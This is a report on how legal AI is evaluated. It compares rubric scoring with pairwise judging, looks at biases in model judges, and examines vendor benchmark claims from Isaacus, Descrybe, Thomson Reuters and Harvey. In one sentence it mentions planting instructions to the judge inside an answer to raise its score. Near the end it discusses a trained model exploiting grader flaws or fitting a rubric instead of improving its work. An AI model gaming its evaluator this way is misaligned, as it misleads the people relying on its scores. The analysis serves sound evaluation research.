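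Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The prompts asked it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. On any given task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, but not both. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

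The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels. They pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is right, .5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. The average was .908 for pairwise choices and .150 for rubric scores. Pairwise choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

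The two methods differed much less on individual judgments. Lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. Pooling widened the gap because about 17 lawyers judged each task by each method, and combining enough judgments turns a modest but consistent preference into a nearly perfect ranking.

Most individual criteria did little to separate the answers. When two answers at different levels were compared on a criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric of this kind can confirm that a memo covers the expected points, but it reveals little about how well the memo argues them.

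Model judges showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 reached a rank correlation of .421 with pairwise choices and −.250 with rubrics, so its rubric scores tended to put the levels in the wrong order. It gave "excellent" answers the most positive points but also the largest deductions:

| Level | Positive points | Deductions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | −1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | −2.3 | 7.6 |
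| Excellent | 10.3 | −3.0 | 7.3 |

Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the "excellent" answer above the "intermediate" one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The deductions may have been unfair, or the longer "excellent" answers may have contained more mistakes, in which case the rubric scored them correctly and their label was wrong. Removing the deductions changed little for the human graders.

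All eight model judges in the study recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics. In comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer 89.0% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. Its rubric scores put that answer ahead only 46.5% of the time.

The main objection is that answers were labeled "excellent" because of the prompt used to produce them, and the legal work itself may not be excellent. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences between answers realistic. But the prompts changed all six qualities together, while a real memo may be thorough but unclear. Legal correctness was not one of the six, so the experiment can't show which method is better at catching a wrong rule.

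Length is a particular worry because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A grader who always chose the longer answer would have outperformed every lawyer and every model judge. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons after the researchers had replaced the weaker answer with a version longer than the "excellent" one. The lawyers chose the "excellent" answer in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

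If length helps the longer answer equally in both versions, the "excellent" answers would win 57.0% of comparisons at equal length, halfway between the two results. About two-thirds of their original advantage would then come from length. This may not be purely bias, because the extra words may have added useful analysis. The new answers could differ in quality as well as length.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed differences that lawyers noticed, but weaker evidence that pairwise choices measure legal quality. Comparisons also give a buyer less information than rubrics. A rubric can show that a product overlooks limitation periods, while a ranking shows only that lawyers preferred another product. A ranking also has no pass mark, so an unsafe memo can come first if the others are worse.

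### Biases in model judges

Self-preference matters most when a developer uses its own model as the judge. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had 11 open-weight models answer questions about images and then grade one another's answers against a reference. After adjusting for how good each model was and how generously it graded, they found that every model favoured its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. The effect may be larger or smaller in legal writing, but even 2.6 points would be enough to reverse many close rankings.

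Drozdov and colleagues looked for leniency towards related models on *Legal Research Bench* and reported none, because each judge model agreed least with the attorneys when it marked models from its own company. Leniency would also lower agreement, so this evidence is not conclusive. A better test would compare how often each judge model passed a criterion that the attorneys had failed, for its own company's models and for others.

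Length affects rubric scores less obviously than it affects comparisons. A longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric lists, and most rubrics don't deduct points for length. On *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher all-pass rates, with a rank correlation of about .7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged roughly 2,320 words, while the attorneys' model answers averaged 536. The correlation may exist because better models write more, and GPT-5.5 came second with only about 990 words. But these rubrics list only things to include, so an answer that buries its conclusion in four pages of background can still get full marks.

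Other surface features also predict what judges prefer. Yang and colleagues used features such as word count, reading difficulty and the number of headings and list items, but not the legal content, to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored .75 for GPT-5.4-mini, .67 for the lawyers and .57 for GPT-5.4. Model judges may therefore be more or less sensitive to appearance than lawyers are, depending on the model.

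A classifier can partly predict a judge's verdict without seeing the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier on the text of rubric criteria from health and research benchmarks, and it predicted the judge's pass or fail verdicts better than chance. On its own, this could be harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that requires them to mention a rare drug interaction, and a classifier can learn that.

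To rule this out, they also tested whether the judge's verdict changed when the evidence did. They had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, and the judge changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. When they reversed the criterion's meaning and kept the answer the same, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

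The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, some of which may not have been true opposites. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current leading model would mark legal answers. The test would be easy to repeat on a legal benchmark. A developer could take an answer that says the covenant is unenforceable, reverse its reasoning and conclusion, and check that the judge changes its verdict on the relevant criteria.

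People can also raise an answer's score by placing instructions to the judge inside it.

### Why agreement between judges is not validity

Companies sometimes support a rubric score by showing that several model judges give similar marks. This agreement is evidence of reliability, but it is evidence of validity only if the judges' mistakes are independent, as the formula for averaging graders assumes. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, such as favoring long answers or missing that a memo applies the wrong legal test. Adding more of these judges makes the average score more stable but does not correct the mistakes they share.

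The legal benchmark *Magis-Bench* is based on Brazilian exams for magistrates. Nagl reports that its model judges agreed almost perfectly on the results, with a coefficient of .98 out of 1, but that the paper compared them only with each other, not with human graders. Their agreement doesn't show whether human graders would give the same marks. Ten model judges could have given each of the three Polish judgments nearly identical marks even if those judgments failed the exam.

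Panels can help when there is a clear answer to check against. In the image study by Teja and colleagues, a majority vote of all 11 models matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Legal questions are harder because a dissenting grader may have a good point. In a study of Thai bar-exam essays, three examiners interpreted an unclear grading regulation differently. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A larger panel of the same models would have made that reading look even more mistaken.

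A grader's marks can correlate perfectly with a lawyer's even if they are always three points higher. The difference wouldn't affect a ranking, but on the German scale it would pass an answer worth only one point.

Nagl proposes testing a grader on altered answers for which the right change in score is known. Adding padding or an invented authority shouldn't raise the score, and removing the decisive reason should lower it. An answer that takes a different but sound line of reasoning shouldn't lose credit. No published study has yet tested whether an automatic grader of legal answers credits such alternatives, or whether it penalises one early mistake again at every later step.

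## What do legal AI companies' tests of their own models show?

Isaacus, Descrybe and Thomson Reuters have each published tests on which their own legal AI models came first or close to it. All three disclosed enough about their methods for a reader to see where their headline claims go beyond what the figures support.

### Isaacus and its embedding benchmark

Before a language model can answer a legal question from sources, a search system has to find the relevant ones. Many systems use an *embedding model*, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the lawyer's query the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

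Isaacus, an Australian company, makes an embedding model called Kanon 2 Embedder. Its staff also built a benchmark for such models, which Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) describe in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*. Umar Butler wrote in *Show HN*, posted on the forum Hacker News under the name ubutler, that he had the idea for the benchmark while training his own model, because he could find no good one to test it on.

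MLEB has ten datasets with a total of 2,280 queries. Three datasets already existed, and Isaacus built the other seven, mostly from text that outside experts had written. For example, Isaacus took 500 Singaporean court judgments and removed the keywords that law reporters had added, and the model has to match each set of keywords to the right judgment. Isaacus wrote the queries for only one dataset, which describes 45 kinds of contract clause. Isaacus therefore had little influence over the answer key, which was the main source of bias in the experiments with model-written tests.

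Nobody has to judge the results, because the score depends only on where the right documents appear in the first ten results. It is called NDCG@10. For a query with one right document, in position r:

NDCG@10 = 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1), or 0 if r is greater than 10

First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. The published scores are averages multiplied by 100.

On 21 October 2025, Kanon came first of 21 models with a score of 86.03, and Voyage 3 Large came second with 85.71. Butler and colleagues give no margin of error. Each dataset counts equally toward the score, including one that tests matching summaries to software licences and has only 65 queries. Voyage would have overtaken Kanon if it had ranked the right licence first instead of second for six of those queries.

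The order also depends on how much each kind of document counts:

| Model | Court decisions (4 datasets) | Contracts (3) | Legislation and guidance (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 82.96 | 84.67 | 91.48 | 86.03 |
| Voyage 3 Large | 82.33 | 86.05 | 89.87 | 85.71 |
| Google's Gemini Embedding | 75.49 | 77.88 | 91.13 | 80.90 |
| OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large | 75.24 | 79.70 | 83.00 | 78.91 |

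Kanon leads Voyage by 0.63 points on court decisions and 1.61 on legislation and guidance, but trails by 1.38 on contracts. If contracts carry a share w of the weight and the other two kinds split the rest equally:

Kanon's lead = (1 − w) × (0.63 + 1.61) ÷ 2 − 1.38w = 1.12 − 2.5w

The lead over Voyage disappears when contracts make up about 45% of the overall score. In MLEB, they make up 30%. On these scores, a firm that mostly searches contracts should prefer Voyage, and so should one that splits its searches equally between contracts and cases (84.2 for Voyage against 83.8).

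Butler and colleagues criticised an earlier benchmark, LegalBench-RAG, for covering only contracts when lawyers also search cases and legislation. That is a sensible reason to include other documents in MLEB, but the broader mix also put Isaacus's own model, Kanon, in first place. On MLEB's contract datasets alone, Kanon comes third, behind two Voyage models. Outsiders can't tell whether Isaacus finalised the mix of datasets before it saw any scores.

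Isaacus announced the result under the headline *Australian-made LLM beats OpenAI and Google at legal retrieval*. This claim is more robust than Kanon's first-place ranking, because Kanon outscores both companies' models on all three kinds of document and would beat them however the three were weighted. But the headline leaves out Voyage, the closest competitor.

Cohere, which also sells embedding models, is missing from the ranking because its terms of service forbid benchmarking. Butler and colleagues worry about contamination in models from Voyage, Jina and Google, whose terms let them train by default on data from some or all customers. Contamination would raise these rivals' scores, so it can't explain Kanon's lead.

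Contamination could also have helped Kanon. According to its announcement, Isaacus trained the underlying model on millions of legal documents from 38 jurisdictions. Public judgments and acts often contain the keywords and titles that MLEB uses as queries, so any originals in the training data may have contained both a query and its answer. Butler and colleagues don't say whether Isaacus kept the test documents out of its training data.

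Other companies have since published their own rankings. ZeroEntropy's *The Best Embedding Model for Legal in 2026* (2026) ranks the company's own model, zembed-1, ahead of OpenAI and voyage-4-nano. It reports a score of 0.6723 for zembed-1, or 67.23 on MLEB's scale. The legal tests differ from MLEB's, so the score doesn't show how zembed-1 compares with Kanon.

MLEB is good evidence that in October 2025 Kanon was among the best of the tested models at finding English-language legal documents, but not that Kanon was better than Voyage 3 Large.

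### Descrybe's perfect score

Descrybe, a legal research startup, tested its DescrybeLM product on questions written by outsiders. According to the legal technology site LawNext, the company used 200 multiple-choice questions from a practice exam sold by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. Descrybe chose which rivals to compare with its product, ran the test and supplied the rubric for marking the models' reasoning.

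DescrybeLM answered all 200 questions correctly. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23, for accuracies of 88.5% to 93.5%. Descrybe doesn't seem to have handicapped these models, because similar ones got similar scores elsewhere. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Thomson Reuters's model, gives scores of 90.3% to 95.9% on 608 bar questions for four newer models from the same three companies.

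The accuracy score leaves little room for favouritism because the examiners' answer key determines which option is right. There is more room in the reasoning score, for which GPT-5.2 marked all 800 answers on whether they identified the governing legal rule and applied it to the facts. DescrybeLM scored 99.70% on reasoning, ChatGPT 93.41%, Gemini 91.45% and Claude 89.03%.

Descrybe had a human expert write the rubric before scoring began, hid the models' names from the judge, and applied the same rubric and instructions to every answer. The company still acknowledges that the rubric may unintentionally favour DescrybeLM's style. It designed the product to state rules clearly and apply them to the key facts, which the rubric also rewards, and fixing the rubric in advance doesn't prevent that overlap. The judge belongs to the same model family as ChatGPT, but any bias towards its own family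 would have helped ChatGPT rather than DescrybeLM, unless DescrybeLM also builds on an OpenAI model.

DescrybeLM lost points on 27 answers, with an average deduction of about two points out of 100. Most of these answers either didn't fully discuss the wrong options or reached the right answer through a different but defensible legal standard. This suggests that the rubric can penalise sound reasoning. The general models may have lost points in the same way, so legal mistakes may not fully explain their lower reasoning scores.

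Descrybe most emphasizes the tone of the wrong answers. The judge flagged 49 of the general models' 52 mistakes as "confidently wrong". This is a useful warning about those models, but DescrybeLM made no mistakes, so the test can't show whether it would sound any less confident when wrong.

The company also argues that checking one general model against another is an unreliable safeguard. There were 40 questions that at least one of the three models missed, and only one that all three missed. The models made 52 mistakes in total, so ten questions must have been missed by exactly two models and 29 by exactly one. Disagreement between the models would therefore have alerted a lawyer to at least 39 of the 40 questions. But two of the three models were wrong on ten of those 39, so a majority vote would have been a poor way to choose the answer.

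Anyone can buy the exam, so Descrybe can't rule out that some of the questions were in the training data of any of the four models, including its own. It had fine-tuned DescrybeLM on a different product from the same examiners, so the models may not all have benefited equally from any contamination. Each model answered each question only once, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

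Descrybe's comparison includes no other legal AI products. Kara Peterson, the company's chief executive, told LawNext that it wanted to learn how purpose-built tools differ from general models. She encouraged other legal companies to run the same test, and Descrybe published its method, rubric, prompt and a log of every score so that they could. Until they do, the result is of limited use to a firm choosing between legal products.

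The data support the claim that DescrybeLM beat three leading general models of the time on one set of bar questions. Descrybe acknowledges that the test didn't cover drafting, citations or research into the law of a particular jurisdiction.

### Thomson on other people's benchmarks

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, built its Thomson model by further training Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, partly on its own legal content. In July 2026, Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, described Thomson as better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and competitive with Claude Opus 4.8. Their table covered three legal benchmarks and four groups of general ones. These are the legal results as percentages:

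| Benchmark | Thomson | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 82.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| PRBench Legal Hard | 35.2 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 85.7 | 55.5 | 86.9 | 78.1 |

Thomson Reuters wrote none of these three tests, but it ran the models under unequal conditions. According to a note under the table, Gemini and Opus used their reasoning modes, while GPT-5.5 ran in non-reasoning mode, which usually does worse on complex tasks. The Thomson model used *test-time scaling*, meaning extra computation while answering. In the version the technical report describes, the model writes three answers and combines them into a final one.

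When LawNext asked about this, Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that test-time scaling had raised Thomson's overall average only from 0.787 to 0.789. He said that tests of GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode had taken too long to finish before publication, and that he didn't expect them to show a dramatic improvement. He also said that rival companies may use similar techniques without disclosing them.

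The effect was larger than average on PRBench Legal Hard, a set of 250 difficult legal tasks from the data company Scale AI. According to Chen and colleagues, Thomson scored 31.6% when it answered only once, level with Opus and below the 33.3% that GPT-5.5 had scored without its reasoning mode. Thomson's other six scores in the July table are the same in the technical report. Extra computation therefore seems to explain why Thomson came first on PRBench Legal Hard, the only legal benchmark it led.

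The rivals might also have scored higher with the same treatment. When Chen and colleagues tried it on the original Qwen3.5, the model's average over four groups of tests rose by 6.1 points, compared with 2.0 for Thomson. Yet Thomson Reuters's product page advertises the 0.352 score on PRBench as "ahead of every frontier model tested". Hron had told LawNext that the company planned to include GPT-5.5's reasoning results in the technical report, but the report's main benchmark tables list GPT-5.4.

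A comparison between Thomson and Qwen3.5, the model it started from, is more convincing. Thomson Reuters ran both in the same way, and the score rose from 70.6% to 85.7% on Harvey's benchmark, from 78.8% to 82.3% on LegalBench and from 86.8% to 90.8% on the bar questions. It fell from 83.5% to 82.9% on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions. This is good evidence that the training improved Qwen3.5's legal ability, including on tests that Thomson Reuters didn't design.

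Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 6.4 points over seven tests. They describe these as "independently developed public evaluations", which is a slight overstatement because their appendix lists two as in-house tests. In one, models must find drafting errors in contracts, and in the other, they must notice which facts are missing from a legal question. Without those two, the average gain is 4.9 points.

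### Thomson with Westlaw, and rivals with the web

Hron and Schwarz also tested legal research, using 53 questions written by the company's own experts, who listed what a good answer to each should contain. Model judges, which the company had calibrated against experts, scored each answer's *completeness* (how fully it covered those points) and *factuality* (how well the cited sources supported its claims). Thomson could search the company's legal databases, Westlaw and Practical Law, while the rivals searched the open web. Thomson scored highest on both measures.

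LawNext objected that the test compared the sources more than the models, since almost any model should do better at legal research with Westlaw than without it. Hron replied that the company had also given rivals access to its content through a simple research harness. In that comparison, the four models' overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89.

The technical report gives fuller results for models with the same tools:

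| Model | Overall | Completeness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.8 | 89 | 86 |
| Thomson | 88.9 | 87 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5 (before Thomson Reuters's training) | 87.3 | 82 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9 | 85 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 69 | 82 |

Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 (89.8) and GLM-5.2 (89.0), also scored slightly higher than Thomson. The overall score gives about 40% of the weight to completeness and 35% to factuality. The rest goes to relevance and consistency, on which nearly every large model scored close to 100. Thomson Reuters set the weights by asking experts which quality most affected their impression of each of 72 sample answers.

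With equal access, Thomson scored 1.9 points below Opus and only 1.6 points above Qwen3.5, the model it was built from. Thomson's answers were more complete than Qwen3.5's, but their citations supported slightly fewer of their claims. With 53 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. In its launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2026) said that its training and expertise produce "gains that content access alone does not". This test supports that claim for completeness but not for factuality.

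Chen and colleagues instead measure Thomson's gain against an intermediate version, which Thomson Reuters had retrained to change its values and which scored only 78.4 overall. Thomson scores 83 on factuality, up from 71 for the intermediate version but down from 85 for the original Qwen3.5.

The launch presentation in August also left out the strongest rival, Opus 4.8, which beats Thomson in the technical report's version of this test. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the company showed journalists a chart comparing Thomson with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Thomson did not lead with only web access, but it beat both models with the company's content.

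Thomson Reuters has stronger evidence for its complete product. In a blind study, 35 of its attorney editors wrote their own requests, 2,009 of them legal, and compared Thomson's answer to each with a competing system's. Thomson could again search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the rivals could search the web. On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26% to 33%.

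The lawyers rated Thomson's legal soundness about the same as its rivals', with differences between −1.2 and +2.4 points out of 100. They rated it higher on completeness, by 5.1 to 9.5 points, and on usefulness. Much of the preference for Thomson probably came from its databases, since the lawyers also preferred the full system to a version with only news search, by 57% to 24%. The graders' employer had a stake in the result, and links to Westlaw could have revealed which answer was Thomson's. But the study used more than 2,000 requests that lawyers wrote for themselves, which is much closer to ordinary use than 53 fixed questions.

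The results support the claims that Thomson is competitive with leading general models on much legal work, and that Thomson Reuters's lawyers prefer Thomson with Westlaw to those models with only the web. They don't show that Thomson would beat Opus if both had Westlaw, and it didn't do so on the company's own research questions.

### If a stranger had written the tests

An independent author would have had no stake in how much contracts counted in MLEB. That would remove the suspicion that Isaacus chose a mix to suit Kanon, but it wouldn't make the 0.32-point lead more reliable. Cohere's terms would still forbid testing, and models could still have trained on public judgments.

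People outside Descrybe wrote the questions in its test. An outside rubric would remove the resemblance between what the rubric rewards and what DescrybeLM is designed to produce, but the test would still have only a single run and a narrow multiple-choice format. If Descrybe had written a private test itself, it could still have trained on the questions, but contamination might have been less of a problem for its rivals. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for building in-house tests, since other companies can't train on questions they have never seen.

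The unequal settings in Thomson's case affected benchmarks that other organisations had written, so having someone else write them would not have helped. The difference in search tools also came from how Thomson Reuters ran the test, and the company later removed that difference without changing the questions. Authorship matters more for the research rubrics, because Thomson Reuters decided what a complete answer should contain and also trained Thomson to do research in the same harness.

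Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether a model does relatively better on its developer's own tests. Thomson scored an average of 3.1 points below Opus on five legal tests from outside the company, and only 0.4 points below on five in-house legal tests or groups of tests. This would be expected if writing the test helped, but most of the difference comes from the Swiss exam questions, on which Thomson trailed by 11 points. Without them, the average gap on outside tests is 1.1 points, so the check is inconclusive.

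## What does a score mean when the model was trained on tasks built like the benchmark?

Harvey wrote a benchmark for legal agents and then trained its Tenet model on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3, the model it started from. Memorised answers shouldn't explain that gain, but Tenet may have learned what earns points under Harvey's rubrics, which is not quite the same as learning to do better legal work.

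### The Legal Agent Benchmark

An *agent* is a language model that works through an assignment in many steps, opening files and running programs. Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026 because earlier legal tests, including its own BigLaw Bench, mostly covered shorter work such as answering a question about a contract. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 rubric criteria, about 60 per task. Harvey has since added in-house contract work, and *Harvey LAB*, published by Mercor, a data company that works with Harvey, counts 1,749 public tasks. Harvey also keeps a private held-out set of 120 tasks, five from each practice area.

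In one public task, a partner at a law firm asks an agent for a memo on the $458 million purchase of Crestview, a fictional software company. The agent gets eight important contracts mixed with papers that may not matter. It has to find the clauses that take effect when Crestview changes owner, rate the risk each one poses to the deal and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's author planted in the documents. One criterion checks whether the memo notices that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after the sale.

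Harvey counts a LAB task as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the lawyers might have to redo the analysis or a missed risk might surface after closing. This argument is good for risks but weaker for formatting, which LAB's rubrics also cover, because a single unmet formatting criterion can also fail a task.

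LawNext pointed out at the launch that LAB's standard for good legal work reflects choices by Harvey's own team. Harvey also intended the benchmark as training material from the start. Grupen and colleagues write that developers can feed the criteria back into training "as per-criterion reward signals", and anyone can download the public tasks and their rubrics.

### How an agent can pass 96% of the criteria and 27% of the tasks

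Vals AI runs a public leaderboard on LAB's held-out tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 30 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes first with an all-pass rate of 27.1%, yet its criterion pass rate is 96.3%. Suppose every task had 57 criteria, like the Crestview memo, and each criterion had an independent 96.3% chance of passing:

expected all-pass rate = 0.963⁵⁷ ≈ 12%

The real figure is more than twice as high, so the failures must cluster in some tasks. An average task would have 2.1 failed criteria, but 27% of tasks have none, so the other 73% must average about 2.9.

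Differences in rubric length can explain some of this clustering. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 94, the average would still be 57, but independent failures would give an all-pass rate of 25%. Criteria also fail together because LAB's rubrics split one issue into several checks. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle licence can lose the points for the fact, the severity rating, the financial exposure and the recommendation.

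Small differences in criterion pass rate can produce large differences in all-pass rate. On the same leaderboard, Kimi K3 passes 93.5% of criteria and 12.9% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon therefore completes twice as many tasks by meeting about 1.6 more criteria on a task with 57. If those criteria concern missed risks, the difference could matter a great deal to a client. But a model could also double its all-pass rate by getting slightly better at guessing what the rubric's author wanted. (The 85.7% that Thomson Reuters reported for its own model on this benchmark is presumably a criterion pass rate, since it is far above any of these all-pass rates.)

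All-pass grading also magnifies mistakes in the rubric, because one unsolvable criterion makes a whole task impossible to complete. Vals AI reports that, for the current version, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 held-out tasks and replaced one mismatched source document. With those criteria in place, a perfect agent could have completed only 103 of the 120 tasks (86%) if each was in a different task, or 119 (99%) if they were all in the same one.

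At 57 criteria per task, 17 mistakes affect about a quarter of one percent of the criteria, so Harvey's lawyers made few of them. The ceiling also had little effect on models' low scores. A model able to complete 20% of sound tasks would have scored about 17% in the worst case. The ceiling would matter much more once models approached 86%, because the remaining failures would come from flawed tasks but look like the models' fault.

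### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey introduced Tenet on 20 August 2026. Each of Tenet's roughly 1,750 training environments had the same three parts as a LAB task: a short request from a partner, a set of client documents and an expert rubric. Harvey describes the environments as similar to LAB's tasks and says the training data combined synthetic, public and expert-written material. Harvey doesn't say how many of the environments came from LAB. Mercor counts almost the same number of public LAB tasks, so the overlap could be large.

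The training method was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task eight times, and Kimi 2.6, an older model from the same family, judged every attempt against the rubric. The training program then made the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. The reward had three parts, with weights that set how much the first two counted:

reward = share of criteria met + number of legal issues solved + bonus for meeting every criterion

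The bonus goes to attempts that meet every criterion, the same ones the all-pass rate counts. If one attempt at the Crestview memo meets 54 criteria and another meets all 57, the second earns slightly more for its share of criteria and also gets the bonus. This gives the model a strong incentive to meet the last few criteria. Harvey also gave a small advantage to shorter work, which should have discouraged the model from padding its memos to cover more criteria.

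A judge from the Kimi family might give higher scores to writing that resembles a Kimi model's. Most of that bias should cancel out here, because the program compared eight attempts by the same model. But training could still reinforce any feature the judge favored that varied between attempts. If Kimi 2.6 graded memos more leniently when they had a risk table near the top, Tenet would learn to put one there.

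### How large the gain was

Harvey reports that training raised the all-pass rate by 9 points on LAB's held-out tasks and by 2 points on held-out tasks from LAB: Contracts, the extension for in-house work. It says Tenet came second on LAB and first on LAB: Contracts.

In *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the first gain as a relative increase of 82%. Combined with the 9-point gain, that implies a rise from about 11% to 20%, or from roughly 13 to 24 of the 120 tasks. Harvey says Tenet completed 20% more of the contract tasks than K3, but the held-out set has only 50 tasks, so the 2-point gain is one extra task.

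The 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples. Both models faced the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would probably narrow that margin.

The two scores also came from different testers. Harvey ran Tenet itself but took the base models' scores from Vals AI. Harvey had added a tool to the harness that lets an agent declare its work finished, and had trained Tenet with it. Vals AI's later version has the same tool and also prompts any model that stops without using it, instead of ending the run as before. Some of Tenet's gain could therefore come from finishing its runs properly. Harvey ran every model itself on the contracts set, but a difference of one task in 50 is too small to support a conclusion.

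### The earlier GLM-5.1 model

Harvey had already trained a different open-weight model, GLM-5.1, with the company Applied Compute. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that training raised the criterion pass rate from 85.3% to 91.3% on 180 LAB tasks held out of training. The all-pass rate rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, or from about 11 completed tasks to about 23.

This comparison is cleaner than Tenet's because the final evaluations used the same harness and judge for every model. Harvey and Applied Compute also looked at which criteria changed from fail to pass. They traced 243 of these to more exact figures, since the untrained model often rounded numbers such as 1.9 to 2. Another 185 changed because the trained model always produced an output file, and 70 because it invented fewer facts. The net gain was about 600 of the roughly 10,000 criteria.

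Harvey concludes that the improvements "reflect real legal competence", which is a generous reading of these counts. Inventing fewer facts makes legal work better, and giving exact figures often does too. Saving a file is necessary, but it isn't a legal skill. In Harvey's example, the untrained model met 6.1% of the criteria and the trained one met 80.3%. The untrained model had written a faulty program to build its Word document and then looked for the result in the wrong folder.

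Harvey's later work on LAB Diligence, a version with far more documents per task, suggests the same. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria in a harness that let it delegate reading to other agents, and 60.1% after training in that harness. Harvey attributes most of the improvement to the model learning to delegate more of the reading.

The weakest part of the GLM-5.1 test is its judge. GPT-5 Mini marked the final answers. The team chose it partly because it was cheap enough to use in training, so it apparently also supplied the training rewards. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) warns that a capable model "will learn to exploit any flaw in the grader".

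The team first tested the judge, GPT-5 Mini, on criteria where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had agreed, and it gave the same verdict on more than 97% of them. Leaving out the disputed criteria made the test easier, and the judge's verdicts were compared with those of two other models rather than those of lawyers. Even a 2% difference would change about one verdict on a task with 56 criteria, which can be enough to change the all-pass result.

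### Better legal work or a better fit to the test

Each of Harvey's gains could mean that the model does better legal work. If so, a lawyer who received its Crestview memo would find more of the real risks in it and have less to correct.

The model could instead have learned the style of LAB's rubrics. LAB's task writers plant issues across several documents, then write criteria for the facts, severity, dollar amounts and recommended action. After practising on 1,750 such matters, an agent could learn where issues tend to be hidden and which details usually earn points. Held-out tasks follow the same design, so they don't remove this advantage. The effect would resemble what Geva and colleagues found when the same people wrote a model's training questions and its test.

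The model may also have learned to satisfy a particular judge. In that case, its score would fall if another judge marked the same memos with the same rubric.

Tests from other companies help separate these explanations. Mercor's APEX Agents includes long assignments for corporate lawyers. In Crosby's Redline Bench, a model negotiates a contract over several rounds by marking changes in the document. Scale AI's PRBench contains difficult professional questions and grades the answers with expert rubrics.

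| Test | Author | Harness used for Tenet | Tenet's gain over Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | Harvey | Harvey's, with a finish tool | 9 points |
| LAB: Contracts, held-out tasks | Harvey | Harvey's, with a finish tool | 2 points |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Mercor, with Harvey and Box | Harvey's own | About 15 points |
| Redline Bench | Crosby | Crosby's | "Substantial", according to Harvey |
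| PRBench, hard questions | Scale AI | Scale AI's standard settings | 0.8 points (36.0% to 36.8%), not significant |

The 15-point figure for APEX Agents comes from 新智元, and the harness probably explains more than half of it. Harvey compared Tenet with Mercor's published scores, but ran Tenet in Harvey's own harness, which gave direct access to the files. Untrained K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% in that harness, a gain of 8.7 points, which leaves about 6 for the training. Fable 5 also gained 7.7 points in the harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.2. Harvey disclosed all of this in its appendix.

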